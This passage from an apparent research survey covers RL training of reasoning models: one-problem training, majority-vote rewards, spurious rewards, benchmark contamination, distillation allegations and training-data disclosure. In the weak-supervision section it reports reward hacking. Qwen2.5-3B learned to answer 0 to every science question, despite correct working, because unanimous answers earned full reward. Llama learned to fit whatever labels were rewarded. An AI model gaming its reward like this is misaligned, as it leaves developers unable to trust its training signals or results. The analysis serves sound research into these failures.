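The entropy term alone, with no reward for any answer, accounted for 27 of the 39 points gained on MATH-500. Much of that gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. On one test question, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues say that correcting such formatting faults may account for most of the improvement from training on some single problems, and for a similarly large part of the improvement from training on the full set. On AIME 2024, the entropy term accounted for only 2 of the 11 points gained, so a correct reward mattered more on harder questions. Rewarding the wrong answer 4 gave a lower MATH-500 score than rewarding a number the model never produced, presumably because the model sometimes answered 4 and training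 could reinforce only mistakes the model made.

To find these problems, the researchers first trained the model on all 1,209 labeled problems for 500 steps, then ranked the problems by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied. But the choice of problem did not matter greatly. Of the 14 problems they tried one at a time, 12 raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least 28 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer key and raised accuracy by 18 points, and one was too hard for the model and raised it by 9. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach with an artificial problem that combines several subjects. It reports better results from training on this problem than on larger datasets, with gains in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics.

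The choice of model mattered much more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 17.8 points on average from the sail problem, but Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5. Llama gained only 2.3 points when trained on all 1,209 problems, so its small gain was not due to a shortage of problems.

### Majority vote in place of an answer key

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used no answer key. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, has the model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. Training then uses 32 of these attempts and rewards those that match that answer. The researchers trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and tested it on the same questions.

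| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks other than the one it trained on, so it had not just settled on answers to particular questions. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition easier than AIME, a small Qwen model's average accuracy on single attempts ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority votes. As the model improves, its votes become more accurate and provide better labels for the next round.

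The method's success on AIME 2024 is harder to explain, because the first votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right for only 37 per cent of problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92 per cent of the individual rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them also differed from the wrong answer chosen by vote, and so correctly received a reward of 0.

This figure can be high even when the vote rewards only wrong answers. Suppose that 16 attempts include one correct answer, three copies of the same wrong answer, and 12 other wrong answers that all differ. The vote picks the answer that appears three times. It correctly marks the 12 other wrong answers as wrong, so 12 of the 16 attempts are marked correctly, but it rewards only the three copies. Under GRPO, each copy has an advantage of +2.08, while the correct answer has −0.48, the same as the 12 other wrong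 answers. The improvement must therefore come from problems on which the vote is right, or from changes that help on every problem.

Some evidence points to changes of the second kind. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3 per cent of those at the middle level, which suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71.2 per cent of those problems. It had probably learned to stop and give an answer, which it could learn without being given the correct answers.

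#### How a vote locks in a mistake

If the most popular answer to a problem is wrong, training makes that answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this cycle. Eventually every attempt may give the same wrong answer, and the reward can no longer correct the model because the attempts all agree.

Taking more votes does not help when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent of the time, the wrong answer will beat the right one in about four out of five votes of 64 attempts, and in almost every vote of 1,000. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the error caused by a limited sample from the error in the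 model's own majority. They propose more cautious updates for sampling error, but conclude that the majority's bias generally cannot be identified without external supervision.

The size of the majority gives some indication of whether its answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, while those in between could be either. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. A strict threshold still cannot catch mistakes that the model makes confidently, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the majority may reflect a systematic bias on complex problems. Correcting such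 errors requires outside evidence, such as the output of the tool that *Tool Verification* uses to check answers before the vote.

### Problems invented by models

Voting still requires questions, and people usually write those. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model generate its own training problems and learn by solving them. In *CPMöbius* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues argue that such systems are unstable when the problem-writing role is rewarded for stumping the solving role, because the problems can become nonsensical or impossible to learn from. Their method pairs a model that writes problems, the Coach, with a model that solves them, the Player, and rewards the Coach when the Player improves.

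In each round the Coach writes 16 problems, and the Player answers each one 16 times. The majority answer serves as the key. The Coach replaces any problem on which fewer than 20 or more than 80 per cent of the attempts agree with the majority, as too hard or too easy. After the Player has trained on the rest, the researchers measure its accuracy on AMC problems again. The Coach's reward for a problem is then

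share of the Player's attempts that matched the majority × change in the Player's AMC accuracy

If 75 per cent of attempts matched and accuracy rose by two percentage points, the reward is 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015. If accuracy fell, the reward is negative, and the Coach becomes less likely to write such problems.

The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B over six benchmarks rose from 23.3 to 28.8. Three other models gained 2.3 to 4.9 points. These gains are modest, but one of the three models had already scored 59.5 after extensive supervised training, and attempts to train it with a rival method, R-Zero, failed.

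Li and colleagues use "data-free" to describe only the stage in which Coach and Player learn together, when the Player needs no human-written problems to practise on. The system still relied on people to prepare the Coach and measure progress. Before that stage, the researchers trained the Coach on 4,000 problems from an existing dataset. When they skipped this warm-up, the small Qwen model improved only from 23.3 to 23.7. The Coach was also a larger model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and the Coach's reward depended on AMC questions with known answers.

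### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

A reward can also be unrelated to the answer. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of research on faulty verifiers, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the Qwen2.5-Math models also improved when rewarded only for format, or even for incorrect answers. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

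With random rewards, right and wrong answers have the same average advantage, zero, so something other than the reward must cause the improvement. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which soon stops an unlikely token's probability from rising but still lets it fall. A token that starts at 90 per cent can never reach a limit set 20 per cent above its starting probability, because that limit is over 100 per cent. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and the model does more of what it already tended to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in computer code.

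Other researchers object that this bias is too small to carry a useful signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. The dispute remains open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, clipping limits and models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the training problems themselves may contribute little. The study replaced the text of each question with random tokens and gave rewards at random, but kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. After 500 steps, an OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on real questions had risen from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. The gain depended on keeping the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. A model cannot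 learn mathematics from meaningless questions and random rewards, but it can learn to respond to a maths instruction with worked steps and a clearly marked answer.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) supports this reading. Early in training, rewarding the right format alone worked as well as rewarding correct answers.

### What Qwen2.5 had already seen

A more damaging explanation is that Qwen2.5 had memorised some of the test questions. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60 per cent of the text of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. A model can rarely complete a problem word for word if it has never seen it, so much of the benchmark was probably in Qwen's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training with meaningless rewards switches the model from reasoning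 to retrieving stored answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that none of its own training data appears among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Even if that is true, the model may still have seen the test questions. The paper also notes that Alibaba's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and test problems are so similar.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. The model improved steadily with correct rewards. With random or incorrect rewards, it stayed at its original level or made small, unstable gains, which the researchers attribute to learning the format. Its performance quickly collapsed with inverted rewards.

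Results on AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5, support the same conclusion. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on this test, while more of the gain from training on a single problem remained. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 6.7 to 10.8 per cent after training on the sail problem, and to 14.6 per cent after training on all 1,209 problems. One correctly labelled problem therefore brought about half the gain of the full set, compared with nearly all of it on MATH-500. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 4.1-point gain amounts to little more than one problem.

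### Weak supervision across model families

In the most systematic comparison, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (April 2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with few problems, with wrong labels and with rewards that the models generated themselves. The problems came from mathematics, science and two kinds of software-generated puzzle about grids and graphs. Such puzzles seldom appear in pretraining text. For each model they kept only the problems that it solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, so even the runs with few problems relied on a larger set of answer keys to select those problems.

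#### Eight problems

In each run, the researchers noted when the training reward came within 1 per cent of its maximum, a point they call saturation. The table gives the gains up to saturation, in percentage points, from training on eight mathematics problems. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 difficult science questions.

| Model | Steps to saturation | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
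| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

(The study's appendix gives 42.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 and 2.0 for Llama on SCP-Hard.)

For the Qwen models, training on eight mathematics problems worked about as well as training on 2,048, but Llama needed at least 512 to improve meaningfully. Llama mastered the eight problems fastest, but what it learned from them helped it least on other problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the speed of saturation is a sign of whether a model is learning (slow) or memorising (fast).

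This holds better between the two families than within them. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated sooner than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but gained more on MATH-500. On one of the puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saturated after 29 steps and gained 10.1 points, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B took 150 steps to saturate and gained 8.3 points.

Contamination of MATH-500, one of the main benchmarks, also complicates the comparison. After training on eight puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21 points higher on MATH-500. Puzzles about graphs are unlikely to have taught it that much mathematics, so much of the gain probably came from better formatting or easier recall. The puzzles are a cleaner test because software generated them. On these, Qwen also saturated sooner and needed more data.

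#### Wrong labels

To test wrong labels, the researchers sampled 96 answers to a problem and replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong one. This is harsher than a random error because the model already tends to make that mistake. With up to 30 per cent of labels wrong, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with 70 per cent wrong. Once half the labels were wrong, Llama deteriorated in both subjects and Qwen deteriorated on the puzzles.

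Llama's training reward for mathematics rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones. The model could evidently learn to produce whatever answer earned the reward, whether or not any reasoning led to it. A developer who watched only the training reward would not have noticed a problem.

#### Rewards from the model itself

Rahman and colleagues tried majority voting and a reward for self-certainty, which is higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting worked only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in mathematics and science.

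Qwen2.5-3B's failure in science shows that rewarding answers by vote can lead to reward hacking. Its scores rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it began to give the same answer to different questions. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so each earned the full reward. This goes further than reinforcing a shared mistake, because the model had the right answers in its working.

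Zuo and colleagues had reported much better results from voting. Their Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.9 to 61.6 per cent on MATH-500, while the same model deteriorated in Rahman and colleagues' mathematics runs. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves and took 64 votes, while Rahman and colleagues trained on separate problems, took 16 votes and studied long runs. Voting may therefore help a model adapt briefly to a known set of questions and still be unsafe as a lasting substitute for an answer key.

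#### Whether the traces justify the answers

Llama failed even though its answers to the eight mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's. The researchers then had OpenAI's o3 judge whether each trace logically supported its final answer, a property they call faithfulness. In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's had faithful traces. When the researchers counted only faithful traces, Llama's advantage in variety disappeared.

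Faithfulness alone separated the models only in mathematics. In science nearly all traces supported their answers, and on the puzzles Qwen and Llama were about equal. The variety of the faithful traces did match the results in all three subjects, but it was measured on small samples, with eight problems and 16 attempts at each checkpoint. Two other language models agreed substantially with o3's labels, but that check covered at most 16 outputs per checkpoint.

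Rahman and colleagues returned to the Llama-3.2-3B base model to test whether better preparation would help. They pretrained one version further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned both versions on 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning traces or with final solutions only. They then repeated the reinforcement learning experiments with eight problems, with 70 per cent of labels wrong, and with majority voting.

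Only models fine-tuned on traces improved substantially with eight problems or with voting. The model that had both extra pretraining and fine-tuning on traces did best with eight problems, with voting and with wrong labels. The model fine-tuned on traces without the extra pretraining made modest gains with eight problems and with voting, but none with wrong labels. The model given extra pretraining and then fine-tuned on solutions without traces improved only slightly, and only with wrong labels. Meta's own instruction-tuned version stayed flat or got worse under all three conditions.

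This is the best evidence that the difference between Qwen and Llama comes largely from earlier training rather than from fixed features of the models' design. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness itself is the cause. Fine-tuning on traces made Llama's reasoning more faithful, but it also taught the model to write longer solutions and used nearly four times as many tokens as fine-tuning on solutions alone. Any of these changes might have helped.

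### When little supervision is enough

A model already trained thoroughly in a subject may need very little information from the reward. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a finished reasoning model, on old AIME problems with a reward that ignores the answer. The method divides each reasoning trace into steps, groups similar steps, and gives higher scores when the links between groups form tight clusters and short paths. The average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5 to 72.2, compared with 71.7 when the reward used correct answers and 71.1 when it used majority voting. These differences are too small to show that one reward is better than another, but they suggest that the answer key added little for this model on these tests.

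For other models, it may make more sense to keep the answers and drop the reasoning traces. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, trained Llama and Mistral base models on 200,000 questions with reference answers but no traces. The model gets a higher reward when the trace it writes makes the reference answer more probable, so the method needs no verifier and can include questions that no program can mark. They report better results than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

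Very few problems, or an answer key with errors, can therefore be enough if the model already solves some of the problems by reasoning that supports its answers. A developer also needs fresh questions with reliable answers to test the model, because the training reward can keep rising while the model memorises errors or answers 0 to everything. If the training reward levels off while test scores stay flat, Rahman and colleagues recommend spending computing power on earlier stages of training instead of on more reinforcement learning. In their experiments, training on eight problems improved Llama substantially only after it had learned from tens of thousands of worked traces.

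## Where the training material came from

How much supervision a reasoning model needs depends on its earlier training data, which outsiders can seldom identify. In the most disputed case, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accuse DeepSeek of training on the outputs of American models. If they are right, some of the reasoning that DeepSeek credits to reinforcement learning may have come from demonstrations in those outputs.

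If the pretraining text of DeepSeek-V3-Base contained any such outputs, R1-Zero would have learned from them. If DeepSeek used them only in R1's fine-tuning data, they would not have affected the R1-Zero experiment, because R1-Zero had no fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's allegation and DeepSeek's reply

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1's release in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security, an online journal of national security law, reports that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed suspicious activity as early as 2024, when they saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Records of heavy use can show that somebody collected outputs, but not whether any model was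 trained on them, or which one.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its researchers write that they used no synthetic data (text that a model generates for use in training) to pretrain V3-Base. They say some of the web pages they crawled contained answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. But they say they did not intentionally add such answers during the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining. According to Scientific American, they also told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

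These denials leave some of R1's data unexplained. Neither covers the origin of the general examples that DeepSeek reused from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data.

The concession that web pages in the pretraining data contained chatbot answers weakens the claim that R1-Zero learned to reason without demonstrations. A chatbot's answer to a mathematics question usually sets out the steps. Learning to predict such a page raises the probability that the base model assigns to each step, just as supervised fine-tuning would, although the page is mixed in with a vast amount of other text. R1-Zero therefore saw worked solutions during pretraining, though it was given none afterwards. Some of these solutions also depended indirectly on human annotation, because OpenAI had trained its chatbots on example responses and rankings from paid workers. Those workers' errors and preferences could reach DeepSeek's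 model without appearing in any record of its training data.

DeepSeek does not say how many such answers there were. If they made up just 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, that would be 14.8 billion tokens, more than three times the size of R1's fine-tuning set of 800,000 examples.

V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so the answers on these pages presumably came from earlier models that did not produce long traces with many second attempts. V3-Base could have learned to write out steps from these answers, but they are a less likely source of R1-Zero's habit of going back over its work. Liu and colleagues also found that V3-Base was the least likely of the six base models they tested to answer a question given without instructions, which is evidence against its having trained on much question-and-answer text.

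### What replications can settle

DeepSeek ran one experiment to address the suspicion that its base model had been trained on another model's reasoning. It chose Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1, and trained it by zero RL for about 10,000 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | – |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's conventionally trained version | 7.9% | 4.6% |
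| Qwen2-Math-7B after zero RL | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The model could not have copied traces from o1 or memorised AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. Its scores support the conclusion that zero RL can work well without traces from a reasoning model. They do not establish DeepSeek's broader conclusion that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies "autonomously", because Alibaba had specialised this model in mathematics, and its training text may have included many ordinary worked solutions by people or older chatbots. DeepSeek also compares the trained model with Alibaba's instruction-tuned version instead of the base model before reinforcement learning, so the table does not isolate the gain from reinforcement learning.

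*SimpleRL-Zoo* and Kou and colleagues' survey of 18 runs show that other groups have since obtained large gains from zero RL on many base models. This makes DeepSeek's account more believable, because R1-Zero's improvement can be explained without undisclosed use of OpenAI's traces. But these replications cannot establish what was in DeepSeek's own data, and the company could have used another firm's outputs even if it did not need them.

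Like the original, the replications used base models trained on recent web text, which contains chatbots' answers whether or not the developer wants them. The popular Qwen2.5 models had probably been trained on test questions as well. A cleaner experiment would pretrain a large model only on text from before chatbots became common, then apply zero RL. That text would still include textbooks, so to test whether reasoning can arise without any demonstrations, researchers would also have to remove the worked solutions that people wrote. The resulting model would probably not solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to begin.

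### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI repeated its accusation in a memo to a US House committee. According to a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI said people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

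Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract outputs from its model Claude. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a similar effort involving 25,000 accounts over six weeks, according to CyberScoop.

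| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against written criteria, and inoffensive answers on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |
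| Alibaba | 28.8 million | – |

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges attributed to the first three companies, but its alleged prompts are closely relevant to reinforcement learning. In some, DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. This would produce example traces of the kind used in a cold start, though they would be reconstructions and might not match how Claude had reached the answer. In others, it allegedly had Claude grade responses, using it as a reward model for tasks that no rule can check. Anthropic adds that companies may use its models to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning.

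Another company's model could supply problems, worked solutions and judgements that people otherwise provide. A developer that relied on such a model could truthfully report using few human-written solutions, because the human labour would have taken place earlier, at the company whose model it copied.

Anthropic does not date DeepSeek's activity, so its figures cannot show that R1 learned from Claude. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleged in a joint cybersecurity advisory that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3 using American models. The agencies also named Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. According to Caixin Global (2026), they concluded that DeepSeek's claim to have needed very little computing power was false.

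Accusations of distillation can come well before the evidence, as they did with Moonshot. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and within days a White House official accused it of large-scale distillation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president thought it too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's outputs. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, describes researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that by 30 September OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale.

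China's government has replied more fully than the companies. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 2026), a spokesperson said in July that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the agencies' advisory, the ministry again called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral and common technique. The ministry is arguing both that the conduct is unproven and that it would be acceptable anyway.

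Some American companies accept part of the second argument. Caixin Global reports that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised collection of data. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that companies routinely use on their own models, but it objects to fake accounts and violations of terms of service. An intellectual property specialist told Caixin that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which may explain why the accusers have lobbied governments instead of suing.

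The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Outside researchers cannot see the account records behind their claims. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic independently describe similar evasion, and Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. The ministry's July statement addresses none of those details. People at the accused companies probably collected outputs on a large scale. But the public evidence does not establish that R1's reasoning came from those outputs, and Yusuf Mahmood overstated the evidence in telling a House committee, as settled fact, that DeepSeek carried out a distillation attack to create R1.

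### One training example, traced back

DeepSeek's supplement includes a mathematics problem from R1's fine-tuning data, along with the trace that R1 learned to imitate. The problem defines Sₙ as the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n, where the numbers aₖ are positive and add up to 17. The task is to find the n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

DeepSeek does not name the source, but this is the last problem of the 1991 AIME. Each square root is the length of the hypotenuse of a right triangle. If the hypotenuses are placed end to end, their total length is smallest when they form a straight line, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 17²). This is a whole number only for n = 12, when it equals 145, so the answer key needs to contain only "12".

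The trace opens conversationally and soon includes the line "Hmm, okay, let me break this down." DeepSeek's account of its pipeline implies that Dev2 wrote the trace and that DeepSeek kept it because the final answer was correct. Dev2 had learned this conversational style from the cold-start traces. R1-Zero generated those traces, and human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote them. The "Hmm" therefore probably came, through two models, from annotators whom DeepSeek had asked for a more natural style.

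| Link in the chain | What DeepSeek documents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Its text, and that the mathematics problems came from competitions before 2023 | The site or book it came from and the terms of use |
| The answer key | That a program or a model compared each response with a reference answer | Who supplied the reference answer and whether anyone checked it |
| The trace | That Dev2 answered several times and DeepSeek kept correct attempts | How many attempts it discarded for this problem |
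| The cold-start style | Rewriting by people and DeepSeek-V3, followed by a human check | Which traces people rewrote, who those people were and how many mistakes they found |
| The base model | Web pages and e-books | Which pages, and whether they included a solution to this problem |

The last gap matters because worked solutions to old AIME problems are easy to find online. V3-Base may have been trained on several solutions to this problem before any model in the chain tried to solve it. In that case, the trace would draw partly on human-written solutions, even though no annotator supplied one.

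DeepSeek names the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder as sources of its programming problems, but does not state under what licence it used the problems or whether it asked the sites for permission. It also used people's submissions to select the tests for checking solutions, and the supplement does not mention their consent. DeepSeek took its science and logic examples from "publicly available textbooks and online repositories", which shows that the material was accessible but not that DeepSeek had permission to use it.

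DeepSeek has released the weights of R1, R1-Zero and six distilled models, along with code for running them and a sample of data. It has not released the full training set, so outside researchers can repeat the tracing above only for the few examples it has published. The open licence on the weights lets others use the model but does not determine who holds the rights to the problems.

### Keeping test questions out

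DeepSeek describes how it removed test questions in more detail than the rest of its data handling. It filtered out texts that shared a run of ten words with a test question, which removed about six million mathematics texts from the pretraining data. It applied the same filter to its later mathematics data and took those problems only from competitions held before 2023.

A filter of this kind can remove harmless texts that merely sound like a benchmark, because contest problems share many stock phrases. For example, "find the number of ordered pairs of positive integers such that" is already eleven words long. The figure of six million is therefore not a count of leaked test questions.

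The filter can also miss real leaks, as DeepSeek admits. If the 1991 problem were a test question, the filter would catch a page that repeated its last sentences exactly, but not one that reworded the problem and ended with "Which n makes this minimum an integer?" It also wouldn't match a Chinese translation with an English original, and V3-Base learned mainly from those two languages. DeepSeek therefore warns that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated. That includes MATH and GPQA, but not CNMO 2024.

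The rule about dates gives better protection in mathematics, because nobody could have copied a 2024 question into a 2022 contest paper. It is unclear whether DeepSeek applied the same rule to programming problems. LiveCodeBench, one of its main programming tests, draws on Codeforces, AtCoder and a third site, and DeepSeek also took training problems from the first two. The version DeepSeek used contains only problems from August 2024 onwards, so they could have leaked into training only if DeepSeek had collected very recent contests.

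DeepSeek designed this filtering to remove the answers to particular tests, so it doesn't help determine whether R1-Zero learned from demonstrations. The filter would keep a page with a chatbot's careful solution to some other problem, which is appropriate if the only aim is a fair score.

### OLMo-3 and its public data

In late 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit organisation in Seattle, published the training text for OLMo-3 as well as the weights, along with its code and checkpoints from each stage. The institute trained its RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model, using published problem sets in mathematics, programming and other subjects. It also trained the base model with random rewards to see whether its benchmark scores would rise as Qwen2.5-Math's had. It reported no such gain, which suggests that the model had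 not memorised the tests.

With these files, an outsider can search for a test question or trace a model's habit to its source. Kou and colleagues traced OLMo-3's frequent use of "wait" to mid-training, before any reinforcement learning. Nobody outside DeepSeek can do this for V3-Base, because the company has not released its pretraining data or intermediate checkpoints.

The published data also show that OLMo-3's base model was trained on demonstrations. Its mid-training data included reasoning traces, some from other developers' models, such as Alibaba's QwQ. "RL-Zero" therefore describes only the last stage of this model's training too. Here, however, the institute lists the traces, so researchers can take them into account. Its record does not cover the training data of the models that wrote the traces, since Alibaba has not published QwQ's.

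OLMo-3 is not an adequate substitute for DeepSeek's model in this dispute, because its RL-Zero models are about a hundredth the size of R1-Zero and started from a base model trained on long reasoning traces. OLMo-3 shows that a developer can make it possible to trace where training material came from, but it doesn't establish the source of V3-Base's material.

### What developers must disclose in Europe

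The European Union's AI Act requires companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the content they used to train it. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. The requirement also applies to models with open weights.

The template covers training from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment. It sorts data by source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. It has no separate heading for reinforcement learning, so a developer has to list reinforcement learning problems and answer keys under whichever source fits. Large companies must list the top 10 per cent of scraped domains by the amount of content taken.

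A developer must state, under the heading of synthetic data, whether it used AI to generate training data or had someone else do so, particularly for distillation or alignment. It must also name the general-purpose models that produced the data if they are on the market. A summary for a model like R1 would have to mention traces from DeepSeek's earlier models. If DeepSeek had deliberately collected outputs from Claude or GPT for training, it would have to name those models too.

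Chatbot answers that a crawler happened to pick up would count as scraped web text because the developer did not generate or commission them, and the developer need not disclose in the summary that a model wrote them. If the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's data got there this way, as DeepSeek says, they would fall outside the section on synthetic data. A contest site that supplied a few thousand problems might also be too small to appear in the list of domains. The template does not require developers to say who checked the answer keys or how many annotators rewrote traces.

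The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it, with fines, a year later. Models already on the market when the duty took effect, including R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, needed a summary from the start. Under the Act, the Commission monitors whether developers meet the obligation but does not check their training data work by work. An accusation of secret distillation would still depend on other evidence, such as the account records that OpenAI and Anthropic hold.

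## Errors in answer keys, tests and reward models

Developers who use RLVR have to worry about mistakes in the checks rather than in worked solutions. The checks are answer keys, software tests, programs that compare answers with keys, and models that judge answers no program can check. Researchers have found errors in all of these, and a fault in a checking program can affect every attempt in a training run.

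### What one wrong key does

Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times and gets it right 12 times, but the answer key is wrong and matches one of the four wrong answers. Under GRPO, the advantages change as follows.

| Answers in the group | Advantage with the right key | Advantage with the wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| 12 correct answers | +0.58 | −0.26 |
| 1 wrong answer that matches the false key | −1.73 | +3.87 |
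| 3 other wrong answers | −1.73 | −0.26 |

Three quarters of the attempts were correct, but training now pushes the model away from them and towards a single wrong answer. GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, which is useful on hard problems, but here that weight reinforces an error in the answer key.

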